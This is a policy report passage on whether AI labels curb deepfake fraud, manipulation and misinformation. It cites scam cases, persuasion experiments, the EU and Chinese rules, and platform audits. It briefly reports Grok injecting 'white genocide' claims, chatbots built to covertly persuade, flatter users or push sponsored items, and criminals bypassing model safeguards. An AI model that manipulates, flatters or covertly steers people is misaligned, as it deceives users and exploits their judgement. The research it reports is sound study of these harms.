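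*The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, gives broader totals. Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion in 2025 to fraud of all kinds, with or without AI. Impostor scams accounted for over a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses. These figures cannot be added to the FBI's, because the FTC's database includes reports from IC3. Because most victims never report a scam, the FTC estimated that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported.

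Chinese police publish a good deal about fraud but little about AI's share of it. Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026) gives a count only for rumours, of which there were over 170 cases in the first half of the year. Xinhua's *Chinese police arrest 515 suspects for deep-fake fraud* (2023) reported that a special campaign had solved 79 cases of fraud with swapped faces. Police solved 258,000 cases of telecom and online fraud of all kinds in 2025. Neither fraud figure measures how common AI fraud is, because the number of solved cases depends on police effort as well as on the amount of crime.

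Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's annual cybercrime report, describes criminals using AI to impersonate bank help desks and police officers, but does not estimate how often this happens. INTERPOL (2026) says AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. If so, criminals have a strong reason to adopt AI, but the figure doesn't measure how many have.

### Three scams and three conditions

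A label can stop a scam only if three conditions hold:

1. The tool that makes the fake adds a mark.
2. The mark survives the channel that carries the fake to the victim.
3. The victim learns of the mark before paying.

A platform or phone company could also detect the mark and block the fake, so the victim would not need to see the mark.

#### The Arup video call

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, seemingly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee then joined a video conference with people he took to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers to five bank accounts within a week, according to the South China Morning Post. The transfers totaled HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.

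Everyone on the video call except the employee was a fake. Police told reporters that the scammers had found recordings of the real people on YouTube and used them to make the videos in advance, so the fakes never interacted with the employee (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office (Fortune, 2024).

Even if the scammers' tool had written a mark into the metadata, the employee's computer would probably not have received it, because a video call transmits a new stream of pictures and sound rather than the original file. A watermark in the picture itself might have survived, but the conferencing software would have had to check for it and display a warning.

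Such a warning might well have worked. The employee had been suspicious at first, and a notice that his boss's face was synthetic could have confirmed his doubts. He also had several days to stop. But none of the labelling laws clearly requires conferencing software to give this warning, and a telephone call to head office on the first day would have exposed the fraud without any mark.

#### A relative's voice on the telephone

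A father who hears his daughter's cloned voice begging for money has much less time, and the cloning service may not have marked the recording. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, assessed six voice-cloning products in March 2025 and found that most had no meaningful safeguards against fraud, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan was still asking four voice-cloning companies whether they watermarked their audio. The EU and California have since made marks compulsory, so companies that obey those laws should now meet the first condition.

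Labels are harder to use against phone scams. An ordinary call carries no metadata, and compression can damage an audio watermark. Even if a phone could detect what remained of the watermark, it would have to interrupt the call while the scammer was pressing the victim to pay immediately.

#### A celebrity selling an investment

The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre's *Week 30* (2026) describes fake celebrity interviews that promote fraudulent investments as one of the earliest and best-known examples of deepfakes. These advertisements are much better suited to labels than calls are, because the advertiser has to upload a file, which the platform can examine before anyone sees it. If the generator added a mark and the scammer has not removed it, the platform can read it, and that one check protects everyone who would have seen the advertisement.

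Investment scams also leave more time to warn victims, because scammers usually move them from the advertisement to a private chat and build trust before asking for large sums. A warning on the advertisement can come weeks before the main payment, and it may be the platform's best chance to intervene, because the platform often cannot see the chat.

The losses are also larger. Investment fraud made up about 70% of the AI-related losses the FBI counted, and Europol says cryptocurrency investment fraud now happens largely on very large platforms. The FTC says US consumers reported losing over $2 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media.

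A visible notice would not show whether the celebrity had agreed to appear, so the mark would be more useful if the platform responded to it by holding the advertisement and asking for proof of consent.

### Criminals do not label their work

Labeling rules cannot rely on scammers to disclose their own use of AI, because people who want to deceive will not comply. Supporters of labels have several replies to this objection that do not depend on such disclosure.

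Most importantly, the marking duty falls on the company that provides the AI tool, so the scammer doesn't have to cooperate. There is some evidence that this could work. Europol, citing industry intelligence, reports that criminals running automated fraud often use public language models whose safeguards they have bypassed. If they also use public image and voice generators, many of their fakes should now carry marks.

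But Europol also describes a dark web market for models built without safeguards or adapted to remove them, and scammers can remove a mark or choose a tool that adds none. If platforms begin to block marked scams, a growing share of the remaining scammers will have switched tools or learned to remove the mark, so an early success might not last.

Supporters also point out that platforms can filter marked files. But honest businesses advertise with AI too. If one marked advertisement in 100 were a scam, blocking them all would stop 99 honest advertisements for each fraudulent one. To identify the scams, a platform needs other evidence, such as a famous face, a promise of high returns or a newly opened account. Much of that evidence would also identify a scam with no mark. The mark helps most when the platform can't otherwise tell whether a video of a celebrity is genuine.

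Existing law only partly supports this reply. Of the three jurisdictions, only China already requires platforms to look for marks. California's 2027 rule will not require platforms to hold suspicious advertisements for review.

Finally, a mark can help investigators trace a fake to an account, but the name on that account may be false. In October 2025 police broke up a Latvian network that rented out telephone numbers registered to people from over 80 countries. According to Europol, criminals had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. Many scammers also live abroad, where the FTC says legal action is "difficult and expensive".

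A mark could still show that one account had produced dozens of different scam advertisements, which would help police connect cases that looked unrelated. This might protect later victims, though not the first ones.

### Measures aimed at the fraud itself

Reported telecom fraud in China has fallen since about the time the labelling rules took effect in September 2025. From October, reported cases were lower than a year earlier for eight months in a row, according to Xinhua's *China's telecom fraud cases fall for 8 straight months* (2026). In Beijing, cases and losses both fell by about 55% in 2026 (Cao, *Beijing intensifies crackdown on telecom fraud networks*, 2026).

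The timing is poor evidence that labels work. Police credited law enforcement, regulation of particular industries, technical measures, public campaigns and international cooperation. The police had helped dismantle large scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia, and foreign authorities had handed over 58,000 suspects. Those operations stop scams whether or not the callers use AI. Labels may have contributed, but nobody appears to have measured their effect separately.

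Chinese police count the labelling rules among their measures against AI crime, as a way to help the public recognise synthetic content. Their other measures depend less on labels. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a state newspaper, reports that police look for patterns such as repeated video calls from strangers, silent calls that record the person who answers, and video requests from abroad. Local officers then try to warn the likely victim. The national anti-fraud app also lets people check an uploaded video, recording or picture for traces of AI, but a victim has to become suspicious before using it.

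#### Warnings and frozen payments

The FBI has some evidence that direct warnings work. Its Operation Level Up finds people who are losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud and contacts them. PPC Land reports that agents reached 3,780 victims in 2025, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. The bureau estimates this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. Agents stopped one person from selling a house to send the scammers $500,000.

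The estimate is the FBI's own, and nobody knows exactly how much these victims would have lost without a call. Still, the warning has an advantage over an AI label because an agent tells the victim that the investment is a fraud, while a label would disclose only that someone used AI to make the video.

Banks and police can also stop money after the victim has sent it. In 2025 an FBI team that works with banks tried to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 incidents and succeeded with $679 million, or 58%. The rate is probably lower for fraud in general, since this figure covers only incidents that the team took up. But freezing a payment works equally well whether the victim was fooled by a cloned voice, a human impostor or a forged email.

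Reports disagree on how much money China froze in fraud cases in 2025. *Nation ups ante against telecom fraud* (Yang, 2026) gives 217.07 billion yuan ($31.3 billion), while *China solves 258,000 telecom, online fraud cases in 2025* (Xinhua, 2026) gives 21.7 million yuan. One figure is probably a translation error, because the two differ by a factor of 10,000, the ratio between two common Chinese number units. The larger figure is more believable, since the smaller would mean only 84 yuan for each case solved.

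#### Checks before payment

Arup's case shows the value of calling back. An employee who dials a number from the company's own directory will usually reach the right person, because cloning an executive's voice doesn't give a scammer control of head office's telephone line. SecureWorld warns that even a call to a known number is no longer reliable because criminals can clone voices, but that seems too pessimistic. The danger is greater if the number came from the suspicious message or the scammer has taken over the executive's phone.

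A payment delay gives people time to make such a call, but they may not make it. The Arup employee sent money over several days before he checked. For large transfers, a company would do better to also require approval from a second person who has verified the request separately.

#### Making platforms and banks responsible

Advertiser checks are the closest alternative to labels on fake celebrity advertisements. According to PPC Land, reports of AI deepfake scam advertisements fell by 90% after Google changed its policies to target scams that impersonate celebrities. Reports are an imperfect measure, since users don't report every scam. Under the impersonation rule, Google can remove an advertiser whether or not the video is marked as AI-generated.

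Verification also has to involve more than a telephone number, because the Latvian case shows how cheaply criminals can obtain numbers in other people's names. Europol says they use services that supply these numbers to open fraudulent advertising accounts.

Europol also contrasts platforms with banks, which can lose their licences for facilitating financial crime. Large technology companies face no comparable penalty over fraudulent advertising, although the Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Since October 2024, Britain has made banks refund many victims of fraudulent transfers. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious transfers. A platform that had to share the cost of scams it advertised would have a similar reason to look for marks, and to check advertisers whose videos have none.

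## Does knowing that a message comes from AI protect people from manipulation?

A scam works only if the victim believes something false, but manipulation can work with true statements. Manipulating people means influencing them by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, while persuading them ordinarily means giving them reasons they can weigh and reject. Suppose a shop's chatbot detects that a customer is anxious about her health, mentions several rare diseases, and then recommends a vitamin supplement. Everything it says may be true, but the sale depends on her fear. A chatbot can also say something false without manipulating anyone, for example by giving the wrong train time.

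Disclosure is supposed to help because people who know the source of a message can discount it, as they discount praise in an advertisement. Under persuasion knowledge theory, a version of this idea from psychology, people resist more when they recognise that somebody is trying to persuade them. The same reasoning supports both notices on chatbots and labels on content. But unlike the word "advertisement", an AI label doesn't disclose a motive, because AI can be used to explain a subject as well as to sell a product.

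### Labels on political arguments

Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford tested whether labels make AI-written arguments less persuasive (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*). In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though 94.6% of those who saw the label believed it.

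The experiment was a limited test of whether labels protect people from manipulation. The researchers corrected factual errors in the messages and chose topics on which few people hold firm views. Someone who accepts a sound argument for paying athletes has no obvious reason to reject it after learning that AI wrote it. The label also called the model an "expert", and 31% of the readers who saw no label guessed that the author was AI.

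*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for live conversations. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points among people who talked to a chatbot without a notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a notice that it was AI and the EU's label for AI-generated content. The researchers could rule out any effect of the notice larger than 3.7 points. Almost everyone (97.8%) remembered the notice afterwards.

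A likely explanation comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human, so the experiment does not test labels. But if AI persuades mainly through the number of claims it makes, a label would not change the main reason it persuades. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how many of that partner's claims were inaccurate.

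Most of the effect wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Some older studies seem to contradict the null results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But people who call an argument unpersuasive may still be influenced by it, so labels may damage AI's reputation more than its influence. In another study in the survey, people who learned that advice came from AI thought its source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

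A label could even make persuasion easier. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Lu and Tormala found that people were more open to opposing political views, and less hostile to the other side, when they thought the message came from AI. This is welcome when the argument is fair, but it would also help propagandists.

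### Fake confessions and accusations

Deepfakes are a better test of whether people can discount what they know to be artificial, because a faked confession is no evidence of guilt. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a video in which an invented local official, John Carter, admitted taking a bribe. In their second experiment, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning concluded from it that Carter was guilty, compared with 47.1% of those who first read that it had been flagged as a deepfake. The figure was 10.4% among people who watched a version in which background noise covered the confession, so the warning removed about half of the video's influence.

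Some people presumably ignored the warning because they didn't believe it, but others believed it and were still influenced. In a third experiment, a deepfake video showed a vegan influencer seeming to confess to eating meat. Half of the warned viewers who accepted that the video was a deepfake still relied on it to conclude that she had eaten meat.

These numbers come from small groups (only 34 people saw the Carter deepfake with the specific warning), and the characters were fictional. Viewers who knew nothing else about Carter may have treated the video as part of a story they had to complete. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, with 1,250 people in Britain, that had a similar result. In a deepfake video, a witness accused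 a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced the video's effect on judgements of guilt but did not remove it. This case was also invented, so the same doubt applies.

The warning in that experiment said that the content was "likely to be false". A legally required AI label says only that AI made or altered the content, so it would probably protect viewers less. Feelings may also be harder to correct than beliefs. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The bad feelings had largely faded by the end of the week.

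Labels still worked better on video than on written arguments, plausibly because a confession on video persuades by seeming to record a real event, and a label undermines that impression. An argument for a policy depends less on who wrote it, so it remains much more persuasive when labeled.

### Knowing the source without knowing the motive

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Its users knew that Grok was AI, but they could not see why it had started to raise this subject.

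Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler form of persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

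Covert persuasion had a reassuringly small effect, but disclosure does not explain this, since everyone knew they were using AI. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject, and the others usually saw only a brief remark about it in a conversation about something else. These users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but also lose more users.

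The result of the open conversation is stronger evidence against the theory behind disclosure. Participants rated the chatbot in that conversation as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than one that chatted about autumn, but it still changed their minds. Recognising an attempt at persuasion is evidently not enough to stop it from working, though people who recognise it before the conversation starts may resist more.

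Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, provide the strongest evidence that warning people beforehand helps. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Their views changed 48% less than those of people who had not read the warning, a difference of about two points on a 100-point scale. The warning did not measurably reduce their trust in AI in general. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also concludes that disclosing an intention to persuade reduces persuasion, although disclosing only the use of AI did not.

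In one of Orchinik and Rand's experiments, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. That matters for regulation because a company won't announce a hidden agenda, but it can give a general warning without admitting to one.

The case for such warnings is still incomplete. People read this one immediately before a single conversation, and they might pay less attention if they saw it often. The warning also included a statement that AI makes mistakes, so the experiments cannot show which part of the text worked. And a warning that halves the effect of a misleading argument may also halve the effect of a good one. Orchinik and Rand want further research on how to keep the benefits of accurate AI, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories.

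Outside politics, even labelling a chatbot's recommendations as sponsored did not clearly protect people in one experiment. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes how 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books had secretly been designated "sponsored". People who used an ordinary search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for those who used a chatbot that promoted those books. Adding an explicit "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's effect.

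In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A plain AI notice had no measurable effect. Warnings about the flattery made the chatbot seem less objective but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice, and users felt just as understood and cared for. Perhaps people guard their political opinions but see less reason to resist a book recommendation or sympathy. If so, labels would do less to protect people who want comfort, who are also easier to exploit.

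### Are people owed the truth anyway?

A government could accept all these results and still require disclosure, on the ground that people are owed the truth about who or what is addressing them, whether or not it changes what they believe. This argument rests on autonomy, people's ability to run their lives by their own judgement. Believing that the other party is human can affect whether people answer, how long they stay, what they confide and whether they feel they owe a reply. A woman might spend fifteen minutes texting with a campaign volunteer because she thinks another citizen cares about her opinion. If the volunteer is a program, the campaign has deceived her about something that mattered to her, even if her vote stays the same.

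On this view, some of the labels that failed to reduce persuasion still succeeded, because nearly everyone noticed or believed them. The experiments also did not test the choice that matters most here, whether to engage at all, because participants had already agreed to read the message or hold the conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, likewise object that most research measures how opinions change under forced exposure and ignores whether people regard AI outreach as legitimate.

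Critics can ask why AI deserves special treatment, since staff write senators' letters and agencies write executives' posts, usually without disclosing it. If voters are owed the truth about who is addressing them, it seems more important to name the campaign than its software. Participants in the covert group of Velez and colleagues knew that they were talking to AI, and would presumably have objected much more to its secret instructions than to the use of AI. Defenders of labels can answer that a senator has at least signed the letter, whereas possibly nobody has read a chatbot's message before it appears. That answer is good for live conversations, but weaker for a poster that somebody designed with AI and checked before printing, and weaker still for a picture of a lake, which isn't addressed to anyone.

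People can have a claim to the truth even when it would not change their opinions, though someone who judges rules only by their results will say that such information is worth little. For example, a patient may want to know that a trainee will perform her operation even if she would agree to it anyway.

The strongest practical objection is that a notice can shift responsibility from the company to the user. Once a chatbot has identified itself as AI, its maker can argue that anyone who grew dependent on it knew what it was. The flattery experiment suggests that this knowledge gives users little protection. Legislators should therefore not rely on a notice alone, although autonomy is a good reason to require one.

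### Bans and reminders

The EU's AI Act combines labelling with a ban on manipulative uses of AI, as Spearing and colleagues note. Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. According to Recital 29, people may be unable to resist some techniques even when they are aware of them. Legislators therefore did not assume that disclosure would be enough.

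A company that breaks the AI Act's ban on manipulation faces fines of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. This is more than twice the maximum for a missing notice, which suggests that EU lawmakers considered manipulation the more serious offence. But the ban covers only manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which leaves a large gap. A chatbot that secretly steers people towards a sponsored novel probably does not cause that much harm, so the Act's main protection there is a notice that the user is talking to AI. Consumer law may still prohibit the hidden advertising.

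China's rules on humanlike AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, also address manipulation. They cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual companions, but not ordinary customer service or work assistants. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) described the draft rules as an attempt to deal with addiction and other psychological harms.

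Article 18 of the final text, available in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, requires the provider to tell users that they are dealing with AI and not a human. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must repeat, in a pop-up or similar notice, that AI is generating the conversation. The provider must also remind the user to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.

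The first notice makes users aware that they are talking to AI. *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, linked the draft's notices to a "right to informed consent". The later pop-ups, like the EU's periodic reminders for AI companions, mostly repeat what users already know. They may help by interrupting the conversation, as the two-hour reminder does, but almost any message could do that. The pop-ups also reduce privacy, because a provider can detect dependence only by monitoring how people use the service.

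Besides requiring reminders, the Chinese rules ban some forms of manipulation. Article 8 prohibits providers from flattering users into emotional dependence that damages their real relationships, and from using psychological manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions. Article 10 bans services meant to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them addicted. Article 14 bans virtual partners and relatives for minors. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $29,000), even if someone's health has suffered, but regulators can also order a provider to stop the service.

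Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and the provider may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This protects a lonely user whether or not a reminder that the companion is software would have helped.

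## Do people see labels, understand them and judge better?

Making users aware of AI-generated content is a simpler reason for labels, but it still requires platforms to apply them and viewers to notice and understand them. Recent studies suggest that platforms fail to label many deepfakes. They also suggest that viewers who see a label often take it as evidence of whether a story is true, although it discloses only how the content was made.

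### Most people want labels

In early 2026 the media company Meltwater and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 9,869 adults in seven countries, including the United States, France and Germany, and found that 86% wanted brands to disclose when they had used generative AI to create content (Angelo, *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds*). For films and television, Luminate's *Consumers Prefer to Know When Gen AI Is Used* (2026) cites a survey in which 93% of US consumers thought companies should tell viewers about AI use, and 72% thought they should always do so.

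It is easy to agree with such a question, and people who do may never look at a label. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked Americans and Europeans who had just used labels in an experiment whether they wanted the same labels on real social media. 75.7% did and 13.5% did not. In separate focus groups with 18 people, one participant saw no need to label a picture of a dog or a pie but wanted labels on politicians and world events. Most of the others decided that platforms should label every AI image, because they found it too hard to decide which images need a label. That position is closer to China's rule than to the EU's. Half of the participants also worried about how much power labelling would give a platform or public authority.

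None of these surveys covered China, but Chinese users have complained about unlabelled AI content. In February 2026, ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 led to a wave of realistic clips, some impersonating public figures. After users complained, Rednote, known in China as Xiaohongshu, announced its restrictions on undeclared AI posts (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*).

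People also have good reason to want help identifying AI content. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), very few participants thought they could tell by eye whether a human or a machine had written an article, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Those who think they can spot AI may be wrong. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, one group saw a label on every AI image, yet 67.3% of them thought they had noticed AI images without one. The question may have suggested this to them.

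### How much AI content gets a label?

*Drowning in AI Slop* is the most detailed recent audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. At the end of August 2026, the researchers collected 10,722 public posts with images or videos by searching for 20 keywords. Fifteen keywords, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", concerned subjects on which a fake could harm the public. The other five, such as "madewithai", concerned AI itself.

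At least two researchers examined each post in a sample of 500. Using the European Commission's guidelines, they identified 75 deepfakes, 43 of which came from the searches on risky subjects. Of those 43, 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. With so few posts, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The deepfakes in the sample with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

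Labels were much more common on posts found through the AI keywords. People who write "madewithai" under a video are presumably not trying to fool anyone, so viewers of these posts probably needed labels least. The audit will also have missed some of the best fakes, since the researchers found no clear signs of AI in five posts that carried a platform's AI label.

The researchers then tested whether platforms could recognise undisguised AI content. In September they used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and posted them 59 times. A day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the posts (61%). Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. The platforms could have labelled more by reading the machine-readable marks in the files, which the researchers found in 15 of the 17 using free tools. Platforms also removed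 most of the marks during upload, apart from signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still read. Somebody who downloads such a post and shares it elsewhere may therefore pass on a file with no sign that AI made it.

Earlier audits also found large gaps. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), by the research group AI Forensics, examined AI-generated posts that appeared in search results. Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted its own AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in 2025 and repeated the test in 2026.

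| Date | What the auditors checked | Share labelled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI posts on TikTok and Instagram | TikTok: 42%, then 59% later that month; Instagram: 3 of 13 posts | *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* |
| October 2025 | 516 test posts on five platforms | 33% | Indicator |
| March 2026 | Over 200 AI images and videos, posted on five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest | Indicator |
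| August 2026 | 43 deepfakes on risky subjects, on four platforms | 33% | *Drowning in AI Slop* |
| September 2026 | 59 test posts on four platforms | 61% | *Drowning in AI Slop* |

Platforms seem to be improving, although the audits used different tools and samples. Instagram did worst in Indicator's March test and best in September's. YouTube began using a new detection system in May 2026, and labels were much more common on videos uploaded after that. The EU's marking duty did not apply to older AI systems until 2 December, so the next audits may find more marks for platforms to read.

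A mark helps only if the platform looks for that kind of mark. In Indicator's March test, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to the news industry standards body IPTC. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images from Meta's generator that Instagram recognised. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found that only a few platforms do more than add the missing label when users don't disclose AI content. It found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when the platform wrongly labels their own work as AI-generated.

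#### China's figures count labels, not gaps

Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that four months after the rules took effect, the major AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items, and leading social media platforms had added visible notices to more than 220 million. These totals can't be used to calculate what share of AI posts had a label, because they leave out the posts that platforms missed. The difference between them isn't evidence of failure either, since most chatbot answers never appear on social media.

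Xinhua's reporters also found traders openly selling ways to remove AI marks, from simple tools at 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) to custom services costing thousands of yuan. Shen Yulin, deputy director of a provincial computing centre, told them that content that needs a label on one platform may go unnoticed on another after a simple change of format. Test uploads to Douyin or Rednote, like those done on the Western platforms, would show how often this happens.

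### Do viewers notice the label and understand it?

People may not see a label even when a platform has added one. *Drowning in AI Slop* found that only 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description, which took one or two clicks to open. If a platform labeled a third of the deepfakes on risky subjects and showed 60% of those labels directly, only about one in five of these deepfakes would have a label that people could see while scrolling.

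In the focus groups, most people said AI labels had played no significant part in their online lives, and some had never heard of them. Experiments probably overstate how many people notice labels, because participants are paid to look at each post and answer questions about it.

Wording affects what people take a label to mean. In research that Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise, people correctly connected "AI generated" with AI, but thought that "deepfake" and "manipulated" meant somebody intended to mislead them. Another study compared ten label designs. All ten convinced people that AI had generated or edited the content, but people trusted some more than others. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. The new wording probably offends fewer photographers, but it gives viewers less idea of what AI did.

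#### Does "AI-generated" mean "false"?

Altay and Gilardi tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made participants more doubtful of the headlines, though they did not take it to mean "false". Its effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label, according to the health news site Medindia.

The doubt came mostly from what people imagined AI had done. In a second experiment, the label did not make participants more sceptical when they were told that AI had only improved an article's clarity and style. Participants who were told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything were sceptical, as were those given no explanation. Without one, people seem to assume that AI did all the work unsupervised. This supports the EU's decision not to require labels on AI-written news that an editor has checked, since a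 label might make readers wrongly think that nobody had checked it.

Some viewers understand the label more or less as legislators intend. In two experiments on political images, *It Works When It Works* found that labels made people think humans had played a smaller part in creating an image, without changing whether they thought it was true. The effect was the same whether or not AI had made the image, so people believed wrong labels too.

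The effect of a label also depends on the content around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. Readers trusted a profile less when they were told that AI had written it, but only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. A label might therefore affect people less in a feed where nearly everything has one.

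### Do labels improve judgement?

Wang Hao, who runs a bed and breakfast in Lanzhou, posted an AI-made video in August 2025 celebrating his "new Maybach". Old friends called to ask for loans. Wang, who drives a van, told Xinhua that nobody would have believed the video if he had posted it a month later, when new rules would have required a label. Labels suit this kind of case well because the only problem with the video was that it showed a car that did not exist.

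Labels are less useful when the truth of a story doesn't depend on how its picture or text was made. In Altay and Gilardi's early experiments, people believed labelled headlines less and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. More doubt improves people's judgement only if it is mainly about false content. A later British study, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), also found that a label made an article seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. That study used a random sample of adults, while much of the earlier research relied on volunteers.

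#### Labels about origin and labels about harm

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared labels that disclose how an image was made with labels that warn about deception. They showed 7,579 Americans social media posts containing AI images that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, and "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label that both disclosed the use of AI and warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34.

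The label that only disclosed the use of AI also had little effect on whether people expected to share or otherwise engage with the post. A government that mainly wants to stop false pictures from spreading would probably do better with warnings about deception. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that labels should convey whether a change matters to the audience, not just what changed technically. But someone then has to decide what is misleading, and may be wrong or biased, while a label about origin doesn't require that decision.

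The advantage of the stronger warning is uncertain. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026), an experiment with 877 German Instagram users, found that the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" made people doubt images by almost the same amount (0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations). The text under both labels mentioned AI, so participants may have reacted mainly to that.

#### Labels on true stories and real photographs

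Every image that Wittenberg and colleagues used was misleading, so any increase in doubt looked like better judgement. Höltervennhoff and colleagues included true stories as well. Each of their 1,354 participants judged 24 posts, which combined true and false claims with AI images and human-made ones. Some participants saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. Compared with the people who saw no labels, those in the two groups with labels changed their judgements as follows:

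- **False claim with an AI image:** they were better at rejecting it. Participants correctly judged such a post false 84.9% of the time when it had a label and 82.1% when it did not.
- **True claim with an AI image:** they believed it less.
- **False claim with a human-made image:** they believed it more.
- **True claim with a human-made image:** their judgement did not measurably change.

Overall, people shown labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They scored 0.41 on a standard measure where zero means guessing, compared with 0.47 for people shown none, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The pattern suggests that people took a label as a sign that a claim was false and the absence of one as a sign that it was true.

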